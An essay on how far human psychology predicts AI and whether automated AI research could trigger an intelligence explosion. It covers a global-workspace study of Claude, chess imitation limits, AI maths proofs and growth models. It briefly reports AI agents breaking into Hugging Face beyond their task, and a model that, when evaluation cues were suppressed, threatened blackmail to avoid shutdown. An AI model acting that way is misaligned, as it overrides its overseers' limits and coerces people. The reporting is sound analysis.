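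Centaur is still useful to psychologists. Binz and colleagues used it to improve an explicit theory of how people choose between products, by looking for choices that Centaur predicted but the theory missed. Used this way, Centaur shows how much of people's behaviour is predictable, but it doesn't explain that behaviour. Its digit span is better evidence than its average score about whether AI is becoming humanlike, because it shows how the model behaves outside the range of its training data.

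### A global workspace in a language model

The most striking evidence of similarity concerns how a model organises its thinking. According to global workspace theory, proposed by the psychologist Bernard Baars in 1988, the brain contains many specialised systems that work in parallel and mostly in isolation. A person becomes conscious of something when it enters a small shared workspace that broadcasts it to all these systems. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind or reason with it. Walking and parsing grammar normally happen outside the workspace.

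Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something comparable in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and published the results in July 2026 as *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They began with the fact that people can usually report what they are conscious of, and searched for internal patterns that the model is ready to put into words. Let h be the list of numbers the model holds at some layer and position in the text, and h_final the list at the last layer, from which it chooses its words. They calculated

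J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

which measures how a small change to h alters the final list, at the same position or later. The average covers a thousand texts, so that it reflects what a pattern generally disposes the model to say and not its role in one sentence. Multiplying h by J and converting the result into words gives a ranked list. Gurnee and colleagues call the set of patterns behind these words the J-space.

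The words on the list often don't appear in the prompt or the answer. For example, when the model completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the list includes "spider". Replacing the spider pattern with the ant pattern changes the answer from 8 to 6. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a single edit that replaced "France" with "China" while the model answered separate questions about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. All the answers changed to fit China, so the different calculations used the same pattern.

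The model does much of its work without these patterns. Gurnee's team gave it a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then identified the language as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, gave Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the team removed the most active J-space patterns throughout, the model could still write fluently and answer multiple-choice questions, but its score on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero.

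In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed modern global workspace theory, called the result a landmark in consciousness research because it gives scientists a version of the theory whose mechanism they can examine and test. They were also struck that the workspace emerged from training although nobody had designed it, and they suggest that a workspace may be a universal solution for any system that has to reason flexibly. If so, AI and human minds would share a way of organizing thought, which is a more interesting convergence than representing the same pictures as similar.

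In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study whether AI could be conscious, were more careful about what the experiments establish. They think there is strong evidence that some representations are specially available for reasoning and report, but they are less sure that these form one unified system. The method selects patterns with large effects on later words, so their influence on much of the network is partly to be expected, and each pattern might have that influence by its own route. Global workspace theory also describes separate specialised modules that receive the broadcast, and a language model has no obvious equivalent.

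Language models differ from the brain in other ways too. The human workspace depends on signals that circulate through the same circuits, whereas a language model passes information through its layers once for each word fragment it produces. People can hold about three or four items in mind, while the J-space has about 25 active concepts at a time, which Dehaene and Naccache reduce to perhaps six distinct ideas. A person's working memory fades within seconds, but the model can retrieve what it computed at any earlier point in the text. This difference may also help explain Centaur's digit span and the effect of fading memory on reading times. The J-space consists almost entirely of words, though Gurnee's method could find only concepts matching single entries in the model's vocabulary, so it could easily miss an image or a plan with no one-word name.

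The finding does not show that Claude has experiences. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, where information is available for reasoning, speech and action, from phenomenal consciousness, where there is something it is like to be in a given state. The experiments provide direct evidence only about access. Dehaene and Naccache expect the question about experience to dissolve once scientists understand access in enough detail, so for them the result answers much of that question, although they note that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations. For someone who thinks experience requires a living brain, the result shows almost nothing. The experiments can't settle this disagreement, because both sides agree about what the model does.

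### Pachocki's "An Alien Mind"

In "An Alien Mind", published on 6 September 2026, Pachocki argues that people shouldn't expect AI to be humanlike. Machine intelligence comes from repeating a simple optimisation step on an enormous amount of computing hardware, a process very different from the one that produced human intelligence. He concludes that the two are "not directly comparable", and that nobody can assume AI will follow human principles or extend them to new situations as a person would. He also thinks AI could become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them.

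AI's different origin is a good reason not to assume that it resembles a human mind, but it doesn't prove that the two differ, since octopuses and people evolved similar eyes separately. Pachocki's evidence about behaviour is more persuasive. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. They followed a rule against manipulating people, but did other things that were outside their task and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere. A person who refused on principle to trick an employee would probably also hesitate to break into the employer's computers, but the agents broke in. One incident can't establish how often this happens, and people also apply their principles selectively. Still, someone who took the agents' good conduct as a sign of character would probably have wrongly expected them not to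 break in.

### Using human psychology to predict AI

Human psychology is therefore a better guide to some features of AI than to others. It works best for what a model has learned from people, such as which things people consider similar and what they are likely to say or choose. It may also help with the division between deliberate reasoning and routine skill. It is a poor guide to AI's limits, because the best-known human limits, especially those on memory, come from brains and not from the problems brains solve. It is least reliable for motives and values, because a model can produce the right words without the dispositions that usually accompany those words in people.

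A familiar pattern of behavior may have an unfamiliar cause. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 read emails revealing that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. It never resorted to blackmail, but its J-space contained "fake" and "fictional" while it read them. When the researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. Psychologists could have predicted the direction of this change, because they know that people behave better when they think someone is watching. Another of Gurnee's findings would have been harder for them to predict, because human psychology offers no stable example of a reasoning mind that belongs to nobody in particular. The workspace is already present in a model trained only to predict text, before the model has any settled point of view, and the perspective of the assistant called Claude appears in it after further training.

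The methods of psychology seem to transfer to AI better than its findings. Dehaene and Naccache suggested giving Claude the tests they use on human volunteers and patients, and Gurnee's team adapted one that requires people to resist an automatic response. Claude read a passage that hinted at France by mentioning croissants and the Louvre, and had to name either that country or a different one. After the team removed the France pattern from the earlier workspace layers, Claude could still name France, but it was about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name another country. Psychologists devised the test for people, but using it on Claude didn't require assuming that Claude would respond as people do.

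## Whether progress slows or stops near human level

A language model learns from what people have written, so it may stop at their level of skill. People often say that AI is approaching human level, which could be true whether progress levels off just below human level or continues past it without slowing. Chalmers's extension premise requires AI to pass human level, because it holds that soon after AI matches an average human, there will be AI more intelligent than any human.

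### Extendible methods

The extension premise follows if the first human-level AI comes from what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Brain emulation, like biological reproduction, probably isn't extendible, because once an emulation is accurate, making it more accurate only gives a better copy of the same brain.

Emulated brains could still run on faster hardware or work together in large groups, and researchers could modify them or use them to learn how thinking works. Chalmers therefore expects even a non-extendible method to lead soon to an extendible one. He thinks machine learning and simulated evolution are both likely to be extendible. According to a New Atlantis report on one of his talks, he considered simulated evolution the most plausible way to get intelligence that amplifies itself, though in practice machine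 learning has gone much further than simulated evolution.

Going beyond human level may not be easy. Under the scaling laws that Kaplan's group found, networks keep improving, but each equal step takes ten times as much computation as the last. If reaching human level took most of the hardware anyone could afford, developers might know how to go further but lack the hardware to do it for years.

Chalmers also considers whether humans are at a limit. They might be as intelligent as anything can be, or at a local peak where every small change makes things worse, or unable to create anything more intelligent than themselves. He finds these possibilities implausible but says little about why. One reason to doubt them is that some people are far more capable than average with brains of the same general design, so the average can't be a peak. Another is that the size of the birth canal and a power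 supply of about 20 watts limit human brains but not data centres.

### The imitation ceiling

A better reason to expect a plateau is that developers first train language models to predict human text. A perfect predictor would reproduce people's mistakes along with their knowledge. Larger networks and more data would make a model a better imitator, so its skill would approach human skill and then stop rising.

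Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this argument and then found a way around it. Suppose that k experts answer questions, and that fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. A model trained on an equal mixture of their answers, with unlimited data, learns the average

f̄(y | x) = [ f₁(y | x) + … + f_k(y | x) ] / k

If every answer has a fixed value, the expected score of a model that imitates the experts perfectly is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

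Changing how the model picks an answer gets around this. Normally it chooses at random according to its probabilities, but a setting called the temperature, τ, can make it favour the likelier answers. In the usual form, each probability p becomes p^(1/τ), and the software rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes, and as τ approaches zero the model nearly always gives its most probable answer.

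If three chess players each find the best move in some position 60% of the time and otherwise each make a different blunder, a model that averages their play chooses the best move 60% of the time and each blunder about 13% of the time. At a temperature of τ = 0.25, it chooses the best move 99% of the time. Lowering the temperature works like a majority vote, which rejects errors that only one player makes.

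Such a vote can succeed even when most of the voters know nothing. If only one of the three players knows the right move and the other two choose at random among ten moves, the right move gets 40% of the total probability and each other move gets less than 7%.

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training networks with 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. They trained one network only on games by players rated up to 1000, a second on players up to 1300 and a third on players up to 1500. The training data gave the moves as text, without a board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each network then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths, and lost if it couldn't produce a legal move in five tries.

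At a temperature close to zero, the networks trained on games by players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. Someone rated 1500 should score about 95% against someone rated 1000, so the first network was much stronger than the players it learned from. Much of the gain came from a small number of positions. This fits the explanation, because weak players often play reasonably until they blunder, and they blunder in different ways.

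The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that random errors roughly account for the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but not between 1500 and 2000. The stronger players' moves also varied less in common positions. A vote among players can't remove a mistake that most of them share, or find a move that none of them would consider. Zhang and colleagues say their result is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of human experts.

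So there is a ceiling, but it is higher than the best individual's skill when people's errors differ. In 2023, Yudkowsky gave another reason to doubt that a model trained to predict text stops at human ability. The researchers who write the results section of a scientific paper only have to record what happened in their experiment, but a model that could predict those results would have to understand the subject better than they did. This shows that the training task can require more than human ability, but not that a network will achieve it.

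### Learning from practice

Voting recovers knowledge that is already in the data. To go beyond that, a system needs a way to tell whether a new answer is better than the old ones. In a board game, the rules provide this by determining who won.

DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which David Silver and colleagues described in 2017, learned Go without any human games. Its network began with random parameters and suggested moves for both sides. A search program looked ahead from each position and usually found a better move than the network's first choice. Training then adjusted the network to give more weight to the move the search had chosen and to predict the winner. The network was learning by imitation, but the player it imitated kept getting stronger. Silver's group also trained a network on games by human experts. That network was better at predicting experts' moves, but the self-taught player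 beat it within a day of training. AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess.

Reinforcement learning lets language models improve in a similar way on problems whose answers a program can check, even when people don't know the answers in advance. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in a thousand attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. After training on that success, it may solve similar problems far more often and be ready for harder ones.

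Training a model by checking its attempts at problems removes the limit set by human examples, but other limits remain. The model learns nothing from a problem it never solves, so developers have to supply easier problems that lead up to it. The check must also measure what developers want, or the model may learn to pass it without doing the task.

### How long machines took to pass the best players

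Programs took about 38 years to go from beginner to superhuman level at English draughts, reaching it in 1994, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). The date is a little uncertain because the program Chinook won its title that year when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew due to illness (TIME, *machines beating mankind*).

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that AI took about 49 years to go from a beginner's rating, around 800, to the highest rating any person has held, 2882. Crossing the human range in Go took more than 30 years, ending in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020).

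None of these programs stopped improving at the level of the human champion. Chess programs kept improving for at least another 11 years. Draughts programs reached a limit in 2007, 13 years after they passed the human champion, but only because researchers had worked out how to play the game perfectly.

The same history gives little support to the expectation that machines will jump from average to superhuman within a year or two. An average person plays chess at roughly a beginner's level, so the 49 years cover roughly the same interval as the extension premise. That is long even for Chalmers's loose "within decades". However, people made most of the improvements to those programs, and machines later crossed the human range faster in some other tasks. AI Impacts (2020) gives about twenty years for StarCraft, from beginner to high professional level, and three years for classifying ImageNet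 photographs. The ImageNet figure covers a narrower range, from untrained people to trained ones.

### Mathematics in late 2026

FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems with checkable answers, written for the research group Epoch AI. The best score on Tier 4, its hardest level, was about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% on a corrected version and Epoch had declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Scores on such a test have to level off because they can't exceed 100%.

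Unsolved problems don't have that drawback. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026) reports that around the time of Astra's release, Epoch had just announced the second solution in its separate collection of open problems. In May, OpenAI had published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted the technique to disprove another major conjecture.

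Much larger claims followed. On 8 September OpenAI announced that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", a result that Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called massive but controversial. On 6 October the company released more than 700 manuscripts. According to e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal*, they covered 16 problems on which the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin had spent years.

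Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks each step of a proof, lets mathematicians trust some of these results before they understand them. But Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) points out that Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file. Someone still has to check that this statement correctly expresses the original problem. The code may also differ from the accompanying paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, though Hansen thinks the code itself solves the problem.

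| Claim | Announced | Latest reported check |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes equations can blow up (OpenAI) | 8 September | Lean code probably correct, but doesn't match the paper |
| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions (OpenAI) | 26 October | Proof released for experts to study |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis is false (OpenAI) | 26 October | OpenAI reports verification in Lean |
| Yang–Mills theory exists (OpenAI) | 26 October | Five physicists satisfied on 10 November; written proof not released |
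| Riemann hypothesis (Levent Alpöge, with Claude) | 20 November | Lean and Mathlib communities certified proof and statement on 21 November |
| Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force (Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster) | 20 November | Proof depends on a numerical certificate not yet released |

Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the worst-case time needed to solve certain logic problems grows exponentially with their size. The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics* quotes OpenAI's warning that finding faster practical algorithms will take much more research. The Yang–Mills result covers only half of a Millennium Prize problem. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the other half, which concerns the masses of the particles the theory predicts, remains open.

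The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of about 17 million lines of Lean. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities checked it with several independent programs. Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis, and the checkers confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT found that the main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms, so they rely on no additional unproved assumptions. The verified results also include the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for all L-functions.

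The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the Millennium Prizes, accepted in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) that the Claude-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been "formally verified", but expected that people would need long, hard work to understand it. It had not decided whether to award the prize. According to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), James Maynard, an Oxford mathematician and Fields medallist, noted that nobody yet fully understood the proof.

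These results are strong evidence that AI's ability to prove theorems won't plateau at human level. The best mathematicians had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years. In October, OpenAI had claimed a proof of a weaker version, and Jonathan Keating of Oxford said he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime (Hindustan Times, *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, 2026).

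These results are weaker evidence that AI has better ideas than the best mathematicians. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then supplied key steps. OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof builds on work by Tadeusz Balaban in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten told Mint that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. In that case, AI may have contributed more through an enormous amount of skilled labour than through a new kind of insight. This hardly matters for Chalmers's argument, because he measures intelligence by what a system produces.

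### Work without checkable answers

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, accepts that many of the new proofs are correct but denies that they show AI can invent concepts. Training adjusts a network to reduce a number called the loss, and he asks what loss function would lead a network to discover calculus or evolution. Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula using roots solves equations of the fifth degree. Évariste Galois then explained why by relating each equation to the symmetries of its solutions, and his theory transformed algebra. A proof checker would accept Abel's proof but could not measure how much more Galois had achieved.

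Other mathematicians disagree about how far AI will get. In July, Jacob Tsimerman, a 2026 Fields medallist, predicted that within a few years AI would be superhuman at mathematics and also propose conjectures and insightful definitions. Klainerman calls this prediction irresponsible. Terence Tao argued in an October lecture that solving problems is only a means to broader ends, though he did not dispute that AI can solve them, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*.

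Klainerman raises a real difficulty for developers, but discovery is possible without a loss function for it. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, yet they invented calculus. A good concept can also make hard problems easier, so training on hard problems may reward a system for finding one. But the reward can come very late. Siméon Denis Poisson reviewed Galois's paper for the French Academy in 1831 and rejected it as unclear, and Joseph Liouville didn't publish it until 1846. A system trained on expert approval in 1831 would have learned to avoid work like Galois's.

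When no automatic check exists, developers can train a system on ratings from people or other models. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it, so the system may still surpass its judges. But once the judges can't tell which of two answers is better, their ratings stop helping. Training is harder still for business strategy and public policy, because results take years to appear and nobody can rerun the same decision many times. The case for a plateau in such work rests on these arguments, not on measurements like those from chess.

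Programs can check only some of the work in AI research. They can test within hours whether a new training method reduces a small network's error, but they can't determine in advance whether a research direction deserves years of effort.

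## Whether human-level machines would set off an intelligence explosion

An AI system could be better than every human researcher and still improve its successors only slightly, or very slowly. Under Chalmers's amplification premise, superintelligence would instead follow soon after AI passed the human level. The argument is that better AI does better AI research, which produces still better AI. But research also gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, so an explosion requires the researchers to improve faster than the problems get harder.

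The simplest example is Solomonoff's speed explosion, in which the first doubling of processor speed takes two years and all of them together take four. More generally, if the first doubling takes time T and each later one takes q times as long as the last, with q below 1, the total is

T + Tq + Tq² + … = T / (1 − q)

Solomonoff got q = ½ by assuming that every doubling takes the same amount of design work, so designers running on chips twice as fast finish it in half the time. If each doubling took 1.5 times as much work as the last, q would be ¾ and the series would add up to eight years. If each took twice as much, the extra work would cancel the extra speed, and each doubling would still take two years.

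Chalmers makes a similar assumption about intelligence in his proportionality thesis, that each gain brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. He thought a 10% gain would, if anything, lead to a gain of more than 10% in the next generation, because small differences between human designers have large effects. As an example, he said that Alan Turing could design a computer, while an average person would design nothing important. But Turing drew on decades of work in logic, and many engineers helped turn his ideas into machines. The thesis also doesn't specify how long each generation takes, so each system could be 10% more intelligent than the last and take twice as long to build. Predicting whether superintelligence would come soon requires a model that includes time.

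### A growth model of AI research

Models of AI research usually borrow an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the growth of technology. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. In its basic form,

growth rate of A = c · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the amount of research labour and c is a constant. The growth rate is expressed as a proportion, so 0.05 a month means 5% a month. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. Economists usually assume it is at most 1, because adding researchers leads to some duplicated work. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress becomes as technology advances.

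For AI, A usually stands for efficiency, or how much AI labour a given stock of hardware can supply. If AI does all the research and the hardware stays fixed, L rises in proportion to A, and the growth rate of A becomes proportional to A^(λ−β). With r = λ/β, the growth rate rises if r is greater than 1, stays constant if r is 1 (exponential growth), and falls if r is less than 1, although even then A rises without limit. Ord notes that Solomonoff had already modelled this feedback from AI labour to progress in 1985.

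Suppose β = 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. Each later doubling then takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, which is 0.87 times if λ = 1.2 and 1.23 times if λ = 0.7.

| Doubling of A | Months if λ = 1.2 | Months if λ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd | 10.4 | 14.8 |
| 5th | 6.9 | 27.6 |
| 10th | 3.4 | 78 |
| 20th | 0.9 | 624 |
| First ten together | 70 | 363 |
| All of them together | 93 | no limit |

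Ten doublings make A about a thousand times higher. They take less than six years in one case and thirty in the other.

The ratio r determines whether growth speeds up, and the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is still 1.2, but the whole series takes about 179 months instead of 93. These values are also easier to defend because λ stays within its usual limit.

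GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* summarises a paper published in September 2026 by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others, including Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They argue that preliminary evidence suggests the feedback from automating AI R&D could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months or less. Their central estimates, as reported by Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, A would reach infinity after 19 months. Li and colleagues use these numbers only as an illustration, and λ is well above the usual limit.

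A very rapid rise doesn't require r to exceed 1. Chan and colleagues point out that only thousands of people work on frontier AI research today, and that automation could add the equivalent of millions. Suppose research labour suddenly becomes a thousand times larger, with λ = 0.7 and β = 1. Progress becomes about 126 times faster (1,000^0.7). It then slows, but A still rises a thousandfold in about three months, and is ten million times higher by the time growth returns to its original rate. Real automation would be more gradual, and hardware or physical limits might intervene long before A rose that far.

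### Efficiency and capability

Ord calls the process in this model an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, because it produces more AI workers but not necessarily better ones. A thousandfold rise in A is not a thousandfold rise in intelligence. He regards the process as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but adds that nobody has yet modelled an actual intelligence explosion this way.

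Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that in the usual model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. An explosion requires the returns on both to exceed 1. If AI becomes more efficient but can't do new tasks, progress is limited by the people doing the remaining tasks. Learning new tasks without becoming more efficient spreads the same hardware over more work, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow.

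Tadepalli uses the lengthening of the tasks that AI can complete to estimate capability returns at 3.45, with a 95% interval from 0.60 to 8.22. He estimates efficiency returns at 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations, ranging from none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress to 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so measuring it better would help more than measuring anything else in the model.

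The 49% is not an overall probability of an intelligence explosion, because the model covers the hardware that runs AI researchers but not the hardware needed for experiments and training new systems. It also assumes that past relationships between research and progress will continue. Tom Cunningham and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction between efficiency and capability but, according to Tadepalli, concentrate on directly measuring how one quantity responds to another. This approach needs fewer assumptions about how research works but makes less use of historical data.

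### Curves that reach infinity

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a formula to estimates of world population over two thousand years. For the year t, it gives

N(t) = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula's denominator reaches zero on Friday 13 November 2026, when the predicted population becomes infinite. That day has passed, and a little over 8 billion people are alive. The formula had worked well for decades. It gives 5.0 billion for 1990, when the true figure was about 5.3 billion, but about 27 billion for 2020, more than three times the actual population.

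The curve had a plausible mechanism behind it. More people had more ideas, which improved technology, and better technology supported more people, so population growth sped up over the centuries. The loop broke because people began having fewer children even as technology improved. The growth rate peaked in the 1960s, a few years after the paper came out, but the formula's predictions weren't clearly too high until around 2000. A similar curve fitted to a few years of AI progress could also keep matching the data for some time after its mechanism stopped working.

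It would also be hard to recognise a real explosion in its early stages. Li and colleagues studied a version of the growth model in which improvements arrive at random. They asked how many improvements someone would have to see to tell an accelerating process from one that produces improvements at a constant rate. The number is approximately

n = (12z²)^(1/3) · ℓ^(−2/3)

where z is 1.645 for a 5% chance of error, and ℓ is how much each improvement raises the logarithm of the rate at which they arrive. With Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β, and improvements of 1% each, n is about 130. A would have risen 3.6-fold by then. If each improvement were 10%, about 29 would be enough, but A would have risen about fifteenfold. This assumes that the observer sees every improvement as it happens and knows the initial rate, whereas outsiders see only occasional model releases.

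Ord gives a reason to expect that even a successful explosion would stop short of infinite growth. Each round of self-improvement takes time, because a new system needs training before it can do research. He calls this the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity by a definite date only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. In the example with λ = 1.2, the fortieth doubling would have to take less than two days.

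Growth can still be extraordinary with a fixed generation time. If each generation squares the value of A, it goes from 2 to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536 in four generations. It eventually overtakes every exponential curve but is finite at every date. Li and colleagues likewise found that any fixed delay in putting improvements to use rules out infinite growth in their models. These results are a good objection to forecasts of a mathematical singularity, but a weaker one to Chalmers's argument, which needs only enough growth to reach superintelligence.

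### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), argued that AI self-improvement is unlikely to keep accelerating long enough to produce machines far more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find. He cites Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who found in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

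This shows that β is above zero, but an explosion depends on r. When technology grows at a steady rate, the extra labour exactly offsets the extra difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L. Over the period that Bloom and colleagues studied, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about twenty times while research effort doubled about four times, which makes r about 5. For the American economy as a whole, their estimates imply an r of about a third. Ideas are getting harder to find in both cases, but only chips improved fast enough to compensate.

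Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson applied this method to AI software in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared algorithmic improvements with growth in research effort and concluded that the returns could well be high enough for progress to accelerate without any new chips. The comparison is difficult because researchers also had more hardware for experiments every year. If some of the improvement came from the extra hardware, the true return on labour is lower.

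Thorstad also objects that one slow part of the process can hold up the rest. If AI makes 90% of the work instantaneous but leaves the other 10% as slow as before, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Training a large model from scratch, for example, takes months. Eth and Davidson answered that developers could use gains in efficiency to shorten training runs, or concentrate on improvements that don't require starting again. This is plausible, but a developer who uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run can't also use it to train a more capable model.

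Physical limits affect some kinds of explosion more than others. Thorstad notes that engineers can't keep shrinking transistors once they approach the size of atoms, and that computing needs energy and money. Solomonoff's speed explosion would run into these limits quickly. A software explosion doesn't need better chips. Today's algorithms are probably far from the best possible, since children learn to talk from much less language than AI systems do. Software must have limits too, but they would refute Chalmers's argument only if they prevented machines from reaching superintelligence.

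Thorstad's remaining objection is that more computing power often brings little improvement. Chess programs have needed exponentially more computation to raise their ratings by equal steps. But chess ratings are logarithmic. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as many points as the opponent in games between them, and a further 400 points multiplies that ratio by ten again. The same history therefore looks like steady progress when measured by ratings and exponential progress when measured by the ratio of points scored. Thorstad's evidence does show that one cannot simply infer a proportionate rise in intelligence from faster hardware, and anyone who uses the growth model still has to say how much intelligence each doubling of efficiency provides.

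Each of these objections makes an explosion less certain, but none shows that r is below 1 for AI research. Thorstad's best point is about the burden of proof. An explosion requires acceleration to last through many generations, and a few years of data can't show that it will.

### Whether hardware would hold back research

AI researchers have to run experiments, and a million automated researchers would have to share the same chips. What happens then depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Let K be the hardware for experiments and L the labour, both starting at 1. If the two are equally important, research output is

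R = [ ½K^ρ + ½L^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ measures how easily one replaces the other. Suppose labour rises a hundredfold and hardware stays fixed. If ρ = ½, output rises about thirtyfold. If ρ = −1, it rises to 1.98, and no amount of further labour can take it past 2.

In 2025, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and hardware can replace each other in AI research, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their baseline analysis suggested that the two replace each other easily. But testing an idea on the largest models takes more computing power every year as the models grow. When Whitfill and Wu accounted for this, they estimated that hardware and labour are complements, which would stop an explosion based on software alone. Data from four companies is too limited to choose between the two analyses.

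Eth and Davidson think automated researchers could work around a hardware shortage by choosing experiments more carefully and running smaller ones. How much this helps depends on whether results from small models carry over to large ones. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that the transformer's advantage over the networks it replaced grows with scale, so a small test would have understated its value.

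More recent evidence from inside a company points the other way. Researchers from METR, a non-profit evaluator, studied Anthropic for eleven weeks in 2026 and found no convincing evidence of major bottlenecks that would slow progress over the next year, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. But that judgement covers only one year, during which Anthropic can keep adding hardware, while Whitfill and Wu's two analyses disagree about what happens when AI labour grows far faster than hardware.

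### How much AI research AI systems do

According to GovAI, Anthropic reported that by August 2026 AI systems were doing 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. The futurist Ramez Naam says that on the company's chart, AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of the work but completes none of it entirely by itself.

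Naam thinks these systems are a long way from running research alone. He cites OpenAI's records of its own research tasks, in which the company's models succeeded without human help on only 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Their success rate fell to 80% for tasks of about 15 minutes, whereas scores on general benchmarks suggest it would not fall that far until tasks took about four hours. He estimates that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

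The gap between benchmarks and real work is informative, but the 15-minute figure is sensitive to small changes. If success is only 86% on the shortest tasks and declines slowly with length, a small improvement could move the 80% point from minutes to hours. Researchers may also step in to save time or change direction, rather than because the model would have failed. A loop in which people help can still speed up, as long as each system needs less of their time than the last.

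A newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, has completed much longer tasks in Anthropic's own tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's blog review of Anthropic's November safety report, quotes METR's account of the tests. Anthropic told METR that the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks, each equivalent to about a month of unpublished academic work. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate Anthropic's research. Benchmark tasks come with a definite question and a way to mark the answer, but choosing the question is a large part of research.

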